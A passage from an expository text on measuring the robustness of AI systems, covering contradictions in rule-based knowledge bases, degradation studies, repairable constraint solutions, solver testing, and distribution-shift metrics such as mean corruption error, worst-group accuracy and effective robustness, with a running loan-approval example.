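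Logicians call this explosion, and it also follows from the definition of entailment. P and "not P" are never both true, so there is no situation in which the premises are true and Q is false. A sound and complete classical engine must therefore answer "yes" to every question once one bad entry creates a contradiction, including both whether the bank owes her a million euros and whether it does not.

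Most rule engines don't derive every conclusion from a contradiction, because they apply only the rules that people have written, and nobody writes "if P, then P or Q". This makes them incomplete for classical logic, but it also limits the damage a contradiction can do. The engine may refuse Ms Okafor or approve her, depending on which record it reads first, but it processes the next applicant normally. A large knowledge base needs some protection of this kind. Around 2001, editors of Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, were sending an average of 1,900 changes a day to the main knowledge base, and nobody could expect all those changes to be consistent.

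Paraconsistent logics are designed to prevent explosion. The philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox allows a statement to be true, false or both, and counts an argument as valid only if its conclusion is at least true whenever its premises are. Suppose P is both true and false, and Q is only false. Then "not P" is also both, and "P or Q" is at least true because P is. Step 4 is therefore invalid, because its premises are at least true but its conclusion is only false. The drawback is that the engine can't use this form of argument anywhere. Given that an applicant's income is on the payslip or the tax return, and that it isn't on the payslip, the engine can no longer conclude that it is on the tax return.

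Another method keeps classical logic but applies it only to consistent parts of the knowledge base. A maximal consistent subset is a part that contains no contradiction and to which nothing more can be added without creating one. Suppose the bank holds the two conflicting records, the fact that Ms Okafor earns 32,000, and the rule that anyone earning at least 30,000 passes the income check. This knowledge base has two maximal consistent subsets, one with P and one with "not P". Both entail that she passes the income check, so the system accepts that conclusion. The subsets conflict on the default, so the system draws no conclusion about it, and a clerk has to look up one record. The method can require a lot of computation, because each independent contradiction of this kind doubles the number of subsets, and twenty contradictions produce more than a million.

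Inconsistency measures put a number on the damage. Suppose the bank has five items about Ms Okafor:

| Item | Share of the blame |
|---|---|
| She has defaulted | 5/6 |
| She has not defaulted | 1/2 |
| Everyone who has defaulted is in the debt register | 1/3 |
| She is not in the debt register | 1/3 |
| She earns 32,000 | 0 |

The items contain two minimal conflicts, which are contradictory sets that become consistent if any one member is removed. The first contains the two statements about the default, and the second contains the claim that she has defaulted, the rule about the register and her absence from it. One simple measure counts the minimal conflicts, which gives 2. Another counts the fewest deletions needed to restore consistency, which gives 1, since deleting "she has defaulted" resolves both conflicts. The logic researchers Hunter and Konieczny studied measures that assign blame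 to individual items. The table uses one of these, which divides the blame for each minimal conflict equally among its members. "She has defaulted" gets the most blame, with 1/2 from the first conflict and 1/3 from the second, so it is the best entry to check first. It may still be true, since the register could be out of date.

Inconsistency measures count contradictions, not wrong decisions, so none of them is a robustness metric by itself. If a clerk overstated every income by 10,000, the records could be perfectly consistent and still lead to bad loan decisions. Fifty contradictions about applicants' middle names would raise the inconsistency score without changing any loan decision. The measures are more useful for describing how severe a test condition is. A tester can add contradictions to the knowledge base, record the inconsistency score and see how far accuracy falls.

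Some contradictions appear only for particular inputs. In an example from Preece, one rule makes every teaching assistant a member of staff, another makes every enrolled teaching assistant a student, and the experts have declared that nobody can be both. The contradiction arises when the input describes an enrolled teaching assistant. EVA could search for such inputs, but its basic check recognised only explicit opposites such as "male" and "not male". It could detect a conflict between "male" and "pregnant" only if somebody had declared them incompatible.

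Preece reports that two checkers, KB-Reducer and COVER, found faults in industrial systems already in use. Yet Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, who compared three verification tools experimentally, observed that no such tool was widely used at the time. They attributed this partly to the shortage of quantitative evidence that the tools worked.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, did well within its domain. In a blinded evaluation of ten meningitis cases that Yu and colleagues published in 1979, outside experts rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists on the Stanford faculty.

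In "Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense" (1984), John McCarthy wrote that if a user told the medical expert system MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were over. McCarthy assumed that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN could not work this out because it had no general knowledge of how events unfold over time, including what happens to an untreated patient.

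McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't detect when a problem is beyond their limits. Making MYCIN treat cholera properly would take a great deal of new medical knowledge. Making it reject cholera cases would be easier, and would reduce its coverage instead of endangering patients. But a check for unfamiliar words would not have been enough, because MYCIN accepted the name of the bacterium and could recommend an antibiotic for it. Someone would have had to realise that advising only antibiotics for cholera is dangerous.

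McCarthy chose the cholera case to make a point, and a single example doesn't show how often MYCIN would have failed on realistic cases outside its domain. Robustness also depends on who uses the program. A doctor and MYCIN together are fairly robust if the doctor supplies the missing common sense, but a patient consulting MYCIN alone would be in danger.

### Degradation studies

Van Harmelen's phrase "performance cliff" suggests that symbolic systems work well up to some point and then fail abruptly. Testers can measure whether a particular system does this. Groot, ten Teije and van Harmelen (2005), in *A quantitative analysis of the robustness of knowledge-based systems through degradation studies*, proposed doing so by making a system's data or knowledge progressively worse and analysing how its output changes. The journal article followed a 2000 conference paper titled *Torture tests*.

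To measure robustness, a tester first scores the system on complete data, using cases with known answers. The tester then deletes or falsifies a small share of the input, scores the system again, and repeats this with larger shares. If the scores plotted against the amount of damage form a flat curve, the system is robust to that kind of damage. A sudden drop is called a cliff. If the system returns a list of candidates, precision and recall show whether it is adding wrong answers or losing right ones.

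Groot and his colleagues applied the method to a large, realistic system for classifying vegetation, and gave it several kinds of incomplete and incorrect input. They concluded that a degradation study can reveal surprising properties of a system. They explained that they compared a system only with itself because earlier quality measures had required comparisons between different systems, which often had nothing comparable about them. For example, a score of 80% at naming plants is neither better nor worse than 80% at diagnosing meningitis. A degradation study instead uses the system's own performance before degradation as its baseline. It also requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, which makes it a candidate for a common metric.

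A plant-identification program that the biologist Roman Ernst built in the 1990s gives an idea of how much the form of the knowledge can matter. It covered 100 common flowering plants of the Mainfranken region in Germany, which users identified from about 40 visible features of the flowers, leaves and stems. Users often misjudge such features, so Ernst needed a method that could tolerate mistakes:

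| Method | How it handled misjudged features |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Rejected, because it usually can't recover from a wrong turn |
| List of each plant's typical features, with frequencies | Very sensitive to mistakes |
| More than 10,000 rules, each giving one feature as evidence for or against one plant | No significant loss with one to three mistakes in about 40 features |

All three methods are symbolic and would cover the same plants. The rules did better than the lists because they also recorded how untypical a feature was for a plant, and because their many small pieces of evidence could outweigh a few errors. Ernst's program also suggests that not all symbolic systems have a "performance cliff".

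For System R, a degradation curve can be calculated without an experiment. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 applicants deserve approval, and that under typical conditions R approves 320 of them and 20 others. It then makes 80 wrong refusals and 20 wrong approvals, which gives its usual accuracy of 90%. Now let each of the three fields be blank with probability q, independently of the others, and let R treat a blank as a failed check. An approval survives only if all three fields are filled in, which has probability (1 − q)³. The expected results, with precision and recall calculated for approvals, are:

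| Share of fields left blank | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 80% | 90% |
| 5% | 94% | 69% | 86% |
| 10% | 94% | 58% | 82% |
| 20% | 94% | 41% | 75% |
| 50% | 94% | 10% | 64% |

R's recall falls below the bank's limit of 85% when about 6% of fields are blank. Each decision flips all at once, but the average over many applicants declines smoothly. It declines fastest at the beginning, where the first 1% of blanks removes almost 3% of R's approvals. Precision stays the same because blanks are as likely to remove a mistaken approval as a correct one. If the programmers had let applicants pass any check whose field was blank, recall could not fall, but R would approve more people who should have been refused.

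Such a curve can be flat even for a system that performs poorly from the start, so the tester also needs to set a minimum acceptable performance. The same percentage of damage can also affect systems differently. Removing 10% of fields at random leaves 27% of complete loan forms missing at least one of their three fields. A plant form with 40 features would lose about four, which may hardly matter.

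Testers can apply the same method to knowledge instead of input. *Mutation-based testing of knowledge graphs* presents a test for software that relies on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. The tester alters the graph and runs the unchanged software against the original test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. This works only if the alteration does not change the correct output. Deleting a flight from a timetable, for example, does change it, because a travel program should then stop offering that flight. When a neural network supplies the facts, its mistakes cause similar alterations during normal use.

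### Solutions that can be repaired

Some symbolic systems search for a plan or timetable that meets a list of constraints. For these systems, robustness applies to the solution as well as the program. If a teacher falls ill, one valid timetable may need a single change, while another may need a complete revision.

*Supermodels and Robustness* (Ginsberg, Parkes and Roy, 1998) defines a robust solution exactly for problems in which every variable is either true or false. A solution is an (a, b)-supermodel if, whenever at most a variables are forced to switch, changing at most b others gives another valid solution. *Super Solutions in Constraint Programming* (Hebrard, Hnich and Walsh, 2004) extends the idea to variables with more than two possible values. In an (a, b)-super solution, if at most a variables lose their current values, the solver can repair the solution by giving those variables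 new values and changing at most b others.

Suppose three variables X, Y and Z can each be 1, 2 or 3, where X must be at most Y and Y at most Z. They might be the days on which builders lay a floor, paint the walls and install a kitchen. The jobs must be done in that order, but several can take place on the same day.

The solution (1, 2, 3) is a (1, 0)-super solution, meaning that it survives any single loss with no other change. If the floor can't be laid on day 1, it can move to day 2. If the painter can't come on day 2, she can come on day 1 or day 3. If the kitchen can't be done on day 3, it can move to day 2. The solution (1, 1, 1) is much less robust. If the floor has to move to day 2, the painting and the kitchen must move as well, so one loss can require two other changes.

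There are ten valid solutions in all, and the worst case for each is easy to work out by hand:

| Other changes needed after the worst single loss | Solutions |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 2, 3) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 3), (2, 2, 2), (2, 3, 3) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1), (3, 3, 3) |

The three most robust plans finish on day 2 at the earliest, while the builders could finish on day 1 with (1, 1, 1). A customer in a hurry might reasonably accept that fragile plan. Some problems have no robust solution. If each job had to take place on a later day than the one before, (1, 2, 3) would be the only valid plan, and it could not be repaired if any day were lost.

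A super solution is robust in the strict sense, so it treats all workers the same regardless of how likely each is to cancel, whether a painter who cancels every second week or a kitchen fitter who has never missed a day. It also counts changes without regard to their cost, although moving a kitchen delivery may be far more expensive than moving a painter.

The amount of checking grows quickly with a. With 100 variables, there are 100 ways to lose one value but 161,700 ways to lose exactly three. Ginsberg and his colleagues showed that, for fixed a and b, deciding whether a supermodel exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether an ordinary solution exists is also NP-complete, but in practice the search for a supermodel can take much longer.

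### Time limits and faults in solvers

A solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of logical conditions. SAT solvers handle conditions on true-or-false variables. SMT solvers also handle arithmetic, text and other kinds of data, and engineers use them to look for errors in software. A solver can answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", or run out of time, so its performance is usually measured by the share of problems it solves correctly within a time limit.

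The choice of time limit can decide which solver looks better. Suppose Solver A solves 90 of 100 problems in 10 seconds each and never finishes the other ten, while Solver B solves 95 in 200 seconds each. With a limit of 100 seconds, A succeeds on 90% and B on none. The SAT Competition, a regular contest between solvers, has used a limit of 5,000 seconds and counted each unsolved problem as 10,000. Under this scoring, A averages 1,009 seconds and B averages 690, so B wins even though it takes twenty times as long on each problem it solves. A success rate means little without its time limit, so a robustness claim for a solver should state how the rate changes with the limit.

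Another way to cope with short time limits is an anytime algorithm, which can give a usable answer whenever it is interrupted and a better one if allowed to continue. Groot, ten Teije and van Harmelen (2004), in *Towards a Structured Analysis of Approximate Problem Solving*, used theorems and experiments to study a classification method of this type. They pointed out that it is difficult to score because there is no obvious measure of how far an approximate logical answer is from the correct one, as there is for an approximate length, whose error can be given in centimetres.

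Solvers can also be sensitive to changes that do not affect the correct answer. Renaming a problem's variables or reordering its conditions can send the solver's search down a different path. Gomes, Selman and Kautz showed in the late 1990s that running times on a single problem can vary enormously when random choices guide the search. A tester can shuffle each problem several times and compare the success rates. If a solver succeeds on 90% of the original problems but only 82% of the shuffled ones, the original figure partly reflected a lucky order. Frequent restarts with new random choices reduce this sensitivity, because the solver abandons an unlucky path before its time runs out.

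Related tests can reveal wrong answers as well as slow ones. If a solver calls a problem satisfiable and then calls a logically equivalent version unsatisfiable, one of the answers must be wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which to be sure that there is a bug. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) used a more elaborate version in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*. They combined two problems with a known answer into a new one with the same answer. In a simplified example, "x > 5 and x < 10" and "y < 3" are both satisfiable. Let z = x + y, and replace one occurrence of x with z − y:

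x > 5 and z − y < 10 and y < 3 and z = x + y

The new problem looks more complicated, but x = 6, y = 0 and z = 6 satisfy it, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" has a bug. The researchers found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two leading SMT solvers. Of these, 29 were soundness bugs, which make a solver give the wrong answer.

In another 2020 project, called OpFuzz, Winterer and colleagues replaced operators in existing problems, for example changing "<" to "≤". Replacing an operator can change the correct answer, so they compared the solvers' answers with each other. In about a year of testing the same two solvers, they reported 1,092 bugs. The developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs, including 184 soundness bugs.

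These figures are not failure rates, because the researchers searched for bugs by running huge numbers of unusual problems. An engineer who uses Z3 on ordinary problems may never encounter a bug, and a solver with more reported bugs may simply have had more testing. Still, the results show that mature programs based on sound algorithms can draw unsound conclusions.

Users can guard against solver bugs by checking each answer. If a solver returns "satisfiable", it can also supply the values, and a simple program can substitute them into the problem to check that they work. If it returns "unsatisfiable", many SAT solvers can supply a proof, which a much smaller program checks step by step. A bug in the solver then usually leads to a rejected proof, so the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

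## Robustness of learned models to changed data

System R fails when its facts or rules no longer fit the world. System C, the bank's learned classifier, can fail for the same reason, but nobody can find the outdated one among its parameters. Training set them jointly to give a low average loss on the bank's past applications. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call this principle empirical risk minimisation. It is a good guide to future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones.

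Rare cases have little effect on an average loss. If 2 in 100 past applicants were self-employed, System C could misjudge most of them with little increase in its loss. Models also learn to use any clue that lowers the loss. If the branch in a wealthy suburb was the first to use a new version of the form, C may learn to favour applications on the new version, and it will make errors when every branch adopts that version. Researchers call such a clue a spurious correlation, or a shortcut. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists shortcuts found in trained models, including image backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical data. A test set from the old distribution can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too.

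### Kinds of distribution shift

Let X be the input and Y the correct answer. P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

| What changes | Usual name | Example for System C |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(X), while P(Y\|X) stays the same | Covariate shift | More students apply, but a student with given finances deserves the same decision as before |
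| The mix of answers, P(Y), while each class looks as before | Label shift | The share of applicants who deserve approval falls from 40% to 20% |
| The relation between input and answer, P(Y\|X) | Concept shift | In a recession, 12 months in a job no longer shows much security |
| The recording of the input | Corruption | A faulty scanner blurs the income field |

Corruption is usually a type of covariate shift, since blur, for example, changes the input but not the correct decision. The names for types of shift vary widely. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a changed mix of classes, while other papers use it for a changed mix of groups, such as regions or age bands. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for inputs from classes the model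 never learned.

A change in the mix of classes can reduce the share of a model's alarms that are correct, even if the model handles each class as well as before. In Google's tumour example, about 4% of patients have a tumour and 75% of the model's alarms are correct. If a clinic used the model for general screening, where 0.4% of patients have a tumour, its recall would still be 95%, but only about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

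The bank can detect a change in the inputs by comparing new forms with old ones, but to detect a change in the relation between form and correct decision, it needs loan officers to judge some new cases. Researchers have developed algorithms that predict how accurate a model will be after a shift, but *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared them, found that they fail on groups with a strong spurious correlation, where a warning would be most useful.

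### Drops and ratios

The simplest metric is the absolute drop, acc₁ − acc₂, where acc₁ is accuracy on a standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on a shifted one. Dividing the drop by acc₁ gives the relative drop. Ben Braiek and Khomh also describe a "robustness score", acc₂ / acc₁, which is 1 when the model loses nothing. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example of two models:

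| | acc₁ | acc₂ | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 6% | 1.25 times |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 16% | 2.4 times |

Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. But B answers slightly more of the shifted cases correctly, so someone who expects the shift to last has no reason to prefer A. The size of a drop in accuracy doesn't show how accurate the model was before or after the shift.

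Ratios can hide a large increase in errors. A model whose accuracy falls from 99% to 98% has a relative drop of 1%, although its errors have doubled. Ratios also don't account for the accuracy of guessing. If two answers are equally common, a model that falls from 60% to 50% has lost its entire advantage over guessing, but its robustness score is still 0.83.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

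*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test for corrupted images. The test applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression artefacts. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, is meant for testing models, not for training them.

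Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate at severity s of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, and a lower figure is better. A relative version replaces every error rate with its increase over the same network's error on clean images, so it measures decline. As percentages, some of the results were:

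| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate rose slightly more from its level on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better accuracy and that robustness had barely changed. DenseNet-121 doesn't fit that account because it was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones.

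The mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, however often each occurs in use. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, consider a driverless regional train, for which fog and heavy rain matter a great deal, whereas a vehicle inside a factory meets neither. They say that measuring a system's overall robustness is generally impractical and recommend measuring robustness against specific, well-defined conditions. An engineer on the train project would learn more from the separate figures for fog and snow than from the mCE.

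The choice of reference model can also change which model scores better, though Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. In an invented example, model P has an error rate of 30% in fog and 60% under blur, and model Q has 40% and 45%. If the reference model's error rates are 50% and 90%, P does better, with a mean corruption error of 63% to Q's 65%. If the reference is always wrong, Q does better, with 42.5% to P's 45%.

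Averaging over severities can hide a similar reversal. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually increased the severity of changes such as snow or a painting style and recorded the severity at which each model failed. For the painting style, a vision transformer (a newer type of network) beat the other models at low severity but lost its lead at high severity. The order of the models stayed the same at every severity of the cartoon style.

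### Worst-group accuracy

Suppose that System C's 93% accuracy consists of 95% for 900 employed applicants and 75% for 100 self-employed ones. Its worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group g:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of acc(g)

C's worst-group accuracy is 75%. If self-employed people came to make up 40% of applicants, and C judged each group as accurately as before, its overall accuracy would fall to 87%. No change in the proportions of known groups could push it below 75%, a guarantee that average accuracy doesn't provide.

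The worst-group figure covers only the groups that someone listed. C might do badly with self-employed applicants under 25, and the 75% would not show this, just as the 93% does not show the 75%. The figure is also noisy when groups are small. With 100 self-employed applicants, the sampling error is about 8 points either way. Taking the minimum also biases the figure downward, because it tends to pick a group that scored low by chance. If 20 groups of 100 applicants all had a true accuracy of 93%, the lowest score among them would typically be about 88%.

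Raising the worst group's score can also lower scores on other cases. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers trained two image question-answering models on more and more examples in which a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. Both models became more accurate on new examples of that kind but less accurate on ordinary images, a decline that worst-group accuracy alone would not show.

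### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues wanted to separate a model's robustness from its general accuracy. They plotted the accuracy of many ordinary models on a standard test set against their accuracy on a shifted one, and fitted a trend, β. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that trend:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

If models with 80% standard accuracy usually score 60% after the shift, β(80%) is 60%. A model that scores 80% before the shift and 66% after it therefore has an effective robustness of 6 points. If models with 90% standard accuracy usually score 74% after the shift, a developer who improves a typical model from 80% to 90% raises its accuracy after the shift from 60% to 74%, but its effective robustness stays at zero.

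Effective robustness does not measure how accurate a model is. A model that scores 40% where the trend predicts 30% has an effective robustness of 10 points but is still wrong 60% of the time. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model after some treatment meant to make it robust and f is the same model without it. In their tests on one set of video frames, models trained to resist deliberately chosen perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for one common network, ResNet-50, such training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models lay above the trend mainly because their standard accuracy had fallen so far.

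Readers have to check which definition of "effective robustness" a paper uses. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term for the ratio acc₂ / acc₁ and notes that this conflicts with the older meaning. By this ratio, the model with 80% and 66% scores 82.5%, and an ordinary model with 80% and 60% scores 75%, whereas the older definition gives it zero.

### From synthetic corruption to natural shifts

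ImageNet-C consists of photographs that a program has damaged. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether models that stay accurate under such synthetic shifts also do so under natural ones, in which nobody has altered the images. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. Every ordinary model did worse on it than on the original test set, although people do about equally well on both.

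Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Robustness to synthetic corruption correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness and accounted for about 6% of its variation between models. Most methods designed to make models robust left their accuracy on changed data about where standard accuracy predicted.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that worked unevenly. One model trained using 300 million images from Google lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection scored slightly below the trend. When the researchers cut the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation.

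Despite these findings, synthetic robustness can sometimes transfer. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects, a treatment based on synthetic image changes gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Taori and colleagues also warned against abandoning research on synthetic shifts. Their data do show, however, that an average over many corruptions should not be treated as a measure of robustness in general.

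Robustness scores also depend on how researchers select the shifted images. A test set built from one model's failures is hard mainly for similar models. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only downloaded photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but among stronger models, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

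### Accuracy before and after a shift

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether the trend appears outside ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains after both axes are rescaled.

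| Task | Shift | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A newly collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Animals in wildlife photographs, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

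In most of these tasks, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of data moved it along the line. Older mathematical theory would not have predicted this, because it bounds the gap between acc₁ and acc₂ by a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. When the distributions differ a lot, that bound allows almost any shifted accuracy.

Miller and colleagues offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Picture two classes as two overlapping clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier as a flat cut between them. The shift moves the clouds' centres closer together by a factor α, spreads the points by a factor γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. In so many dimensions a random push hardly ever lines up with the cut, so it has almost no effect, and

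Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With α/γ = 0.7, an accuracy of 80% falls to 72%, 95% to 88%, and 99% to 95%. The argument requires the push to be independent of the classifier. If an opponent who knows the classifier chooses the direction of the push, the relationship may not hold.

The relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on changed data also breaks down for some shifts that nobody chose. In a dataset of breast tissue images from several hospitals, models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on a new one. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on standard accuracy to pick a model. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure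 as the images, R² rose to 0.93, which agrees with a prediction of their theory.

The line can also slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause models that are more accurate on familiar data to be less accurate after a shift. For instance, a model may memorise mislabelled cases by using irrelevant details, which mislead it when they change.

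### What counts as "shifted" for a model trained on the web?

When Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a typical model had been trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, so blurred ones were new to it. Many current models are trained on enormous collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such public collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression as in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean either that a model copes with new conditions or that it was trained on similar ones.

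Li and colleagues built a replacement for ImageNet-C from six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third cuts it into bent vertical lines. They reduced the task to 16 broad classes and tested 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. Models that all did well on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new images.

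They also trained one large model further on images with the new distortions, without changing the network's design. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on the sticker images and from 45% to 81% on the mosaics, while its accuracy on clean images stayed above 99%. Training on a distortion can thus raise accuracy by about 40 points, and a tester who doesn't know the training data can't tell how much of a model's score comes from having seen the distortion before.

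Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did far better on the other three. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on such tests. The models' mistakes overlapped only weakly with people's, so the models reached their scores in a different way. Li and colleagues think the models probably also use clues in the background.

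The evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar to models is good but indirect. Part of it is that models do poorly on the images, but an image can be hard without being new. The distortions are so artificial that a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle fog on a railway line. The dataset has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. OpenAI and Google haven't published the training data of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so outsiders can't check whether it included a given distortion.

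Researchers still use the old labels for pre-trained models. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) calls ImageNet "in-distribution" and its variants "out-of-distribution" for CLIP, although OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the web and not on ImageNet's training set. Miller and colleagues had already noticed this problem and used "in-distribution" only for the data for the specific task. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of an unseen test domain doesn't mention pre-training, which may already have leaked information about that domain into the model.

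Even when a model's training data are unknown, data can be called "shifted" if they depart from stated typical conditions. A rail operator can compare a model's accuracy in clear weather and in fog without knowing what the model was trained on, and the published ISO/IEC definition does not require this knowledge. However, a claim that the model can handle conditions absent from its training does require knowing what the training data contained. Without that knowledge, good results in fog are evidence that the model works in fog, but only weak evidence that it would work in a dust storm.

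Recent work suggests caution about such extrapolation. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), large pre-trained models did well on datasets with controlled shifts but often less well on real-world ones. Spurious correlations harmed performance more than other shifts did, even when several of those others were combined. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that combine images and text, warns that strong results on everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images, charts or screenshots.

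Language models present the same problem. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examined whether a model's scores on different shifted test sets rose and fell together, after controlling for its score on familiar data. Some pairs of scores rose together, others moved in opposite directions, and the pattern differed from model to model. If robustness were a single trait, all the pairs should rise together. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined how well shifted test sets for question answering reveal a model's reliance on known shortcuts. Some did so less well than an ordinary test on familiar data, partly because the same shortcuts worked in both.

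### Are gains in robustness more than gains in accuracy?

Sceptics argue that if standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy with an R² of 0.99, it is misleading to call a new method that raises both a robustness method, because any improvement would do the same. Controlled comparisons support them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested algorithms designed for unseen kinds of data on seven datasets under equal conditions, and found that careful plain training performed as well as the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent test procedures. *CNS-Bench* found that larger models were more robust, but partly because they were more accurate to begin with.

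Some models clearly depart from the trend linking standard accuracy to accuracy on changed data. DenseNet-121 did better than ResNet-50 on corrupted images despite doing worse on clean ones. On tissue images from a new hospital, models with equal standard accuracy differed by 45 points. Training on varied data has also moved some models above the trend.

How far a model sits above the trend depends on which models define the trend. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to models trained only on ImageNet, which have an advantage on ImageNet's own test set. A model trained on the web lacks this advantage, so its standard score understates its general ability, and it can appear robust for that reason alone. Miller and colleagues tested the idea by applying ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These models lost less accuracy on the newly collected CIFAR-10 sets than models trained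 on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. The advantage of being tested on the training dataset's own test set therefore seems to explain part of the usual drop, and harder test images another part. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) likewise identified a larger share of hard images in shifted sets as a major source of lost accuracy.

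The sceptics seem right about many published methods, at least where a stable trend exists. But the dispute is about what causes a good result after a shift, and a buyer may not need to know that. Suppose System C scores 93% in normal times and 90% in a recession, and the bank can replace it with a classifier that scores 96% and 91%. The new classifier's recession score is exactly what the trend predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. System C's score falls less, and it may well lie above the trend. The new classifier still makes fewer mistakes in both conditions, so a bank that wants good decisions should buy it.

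## Robustness of learned models to worst-case changes of input

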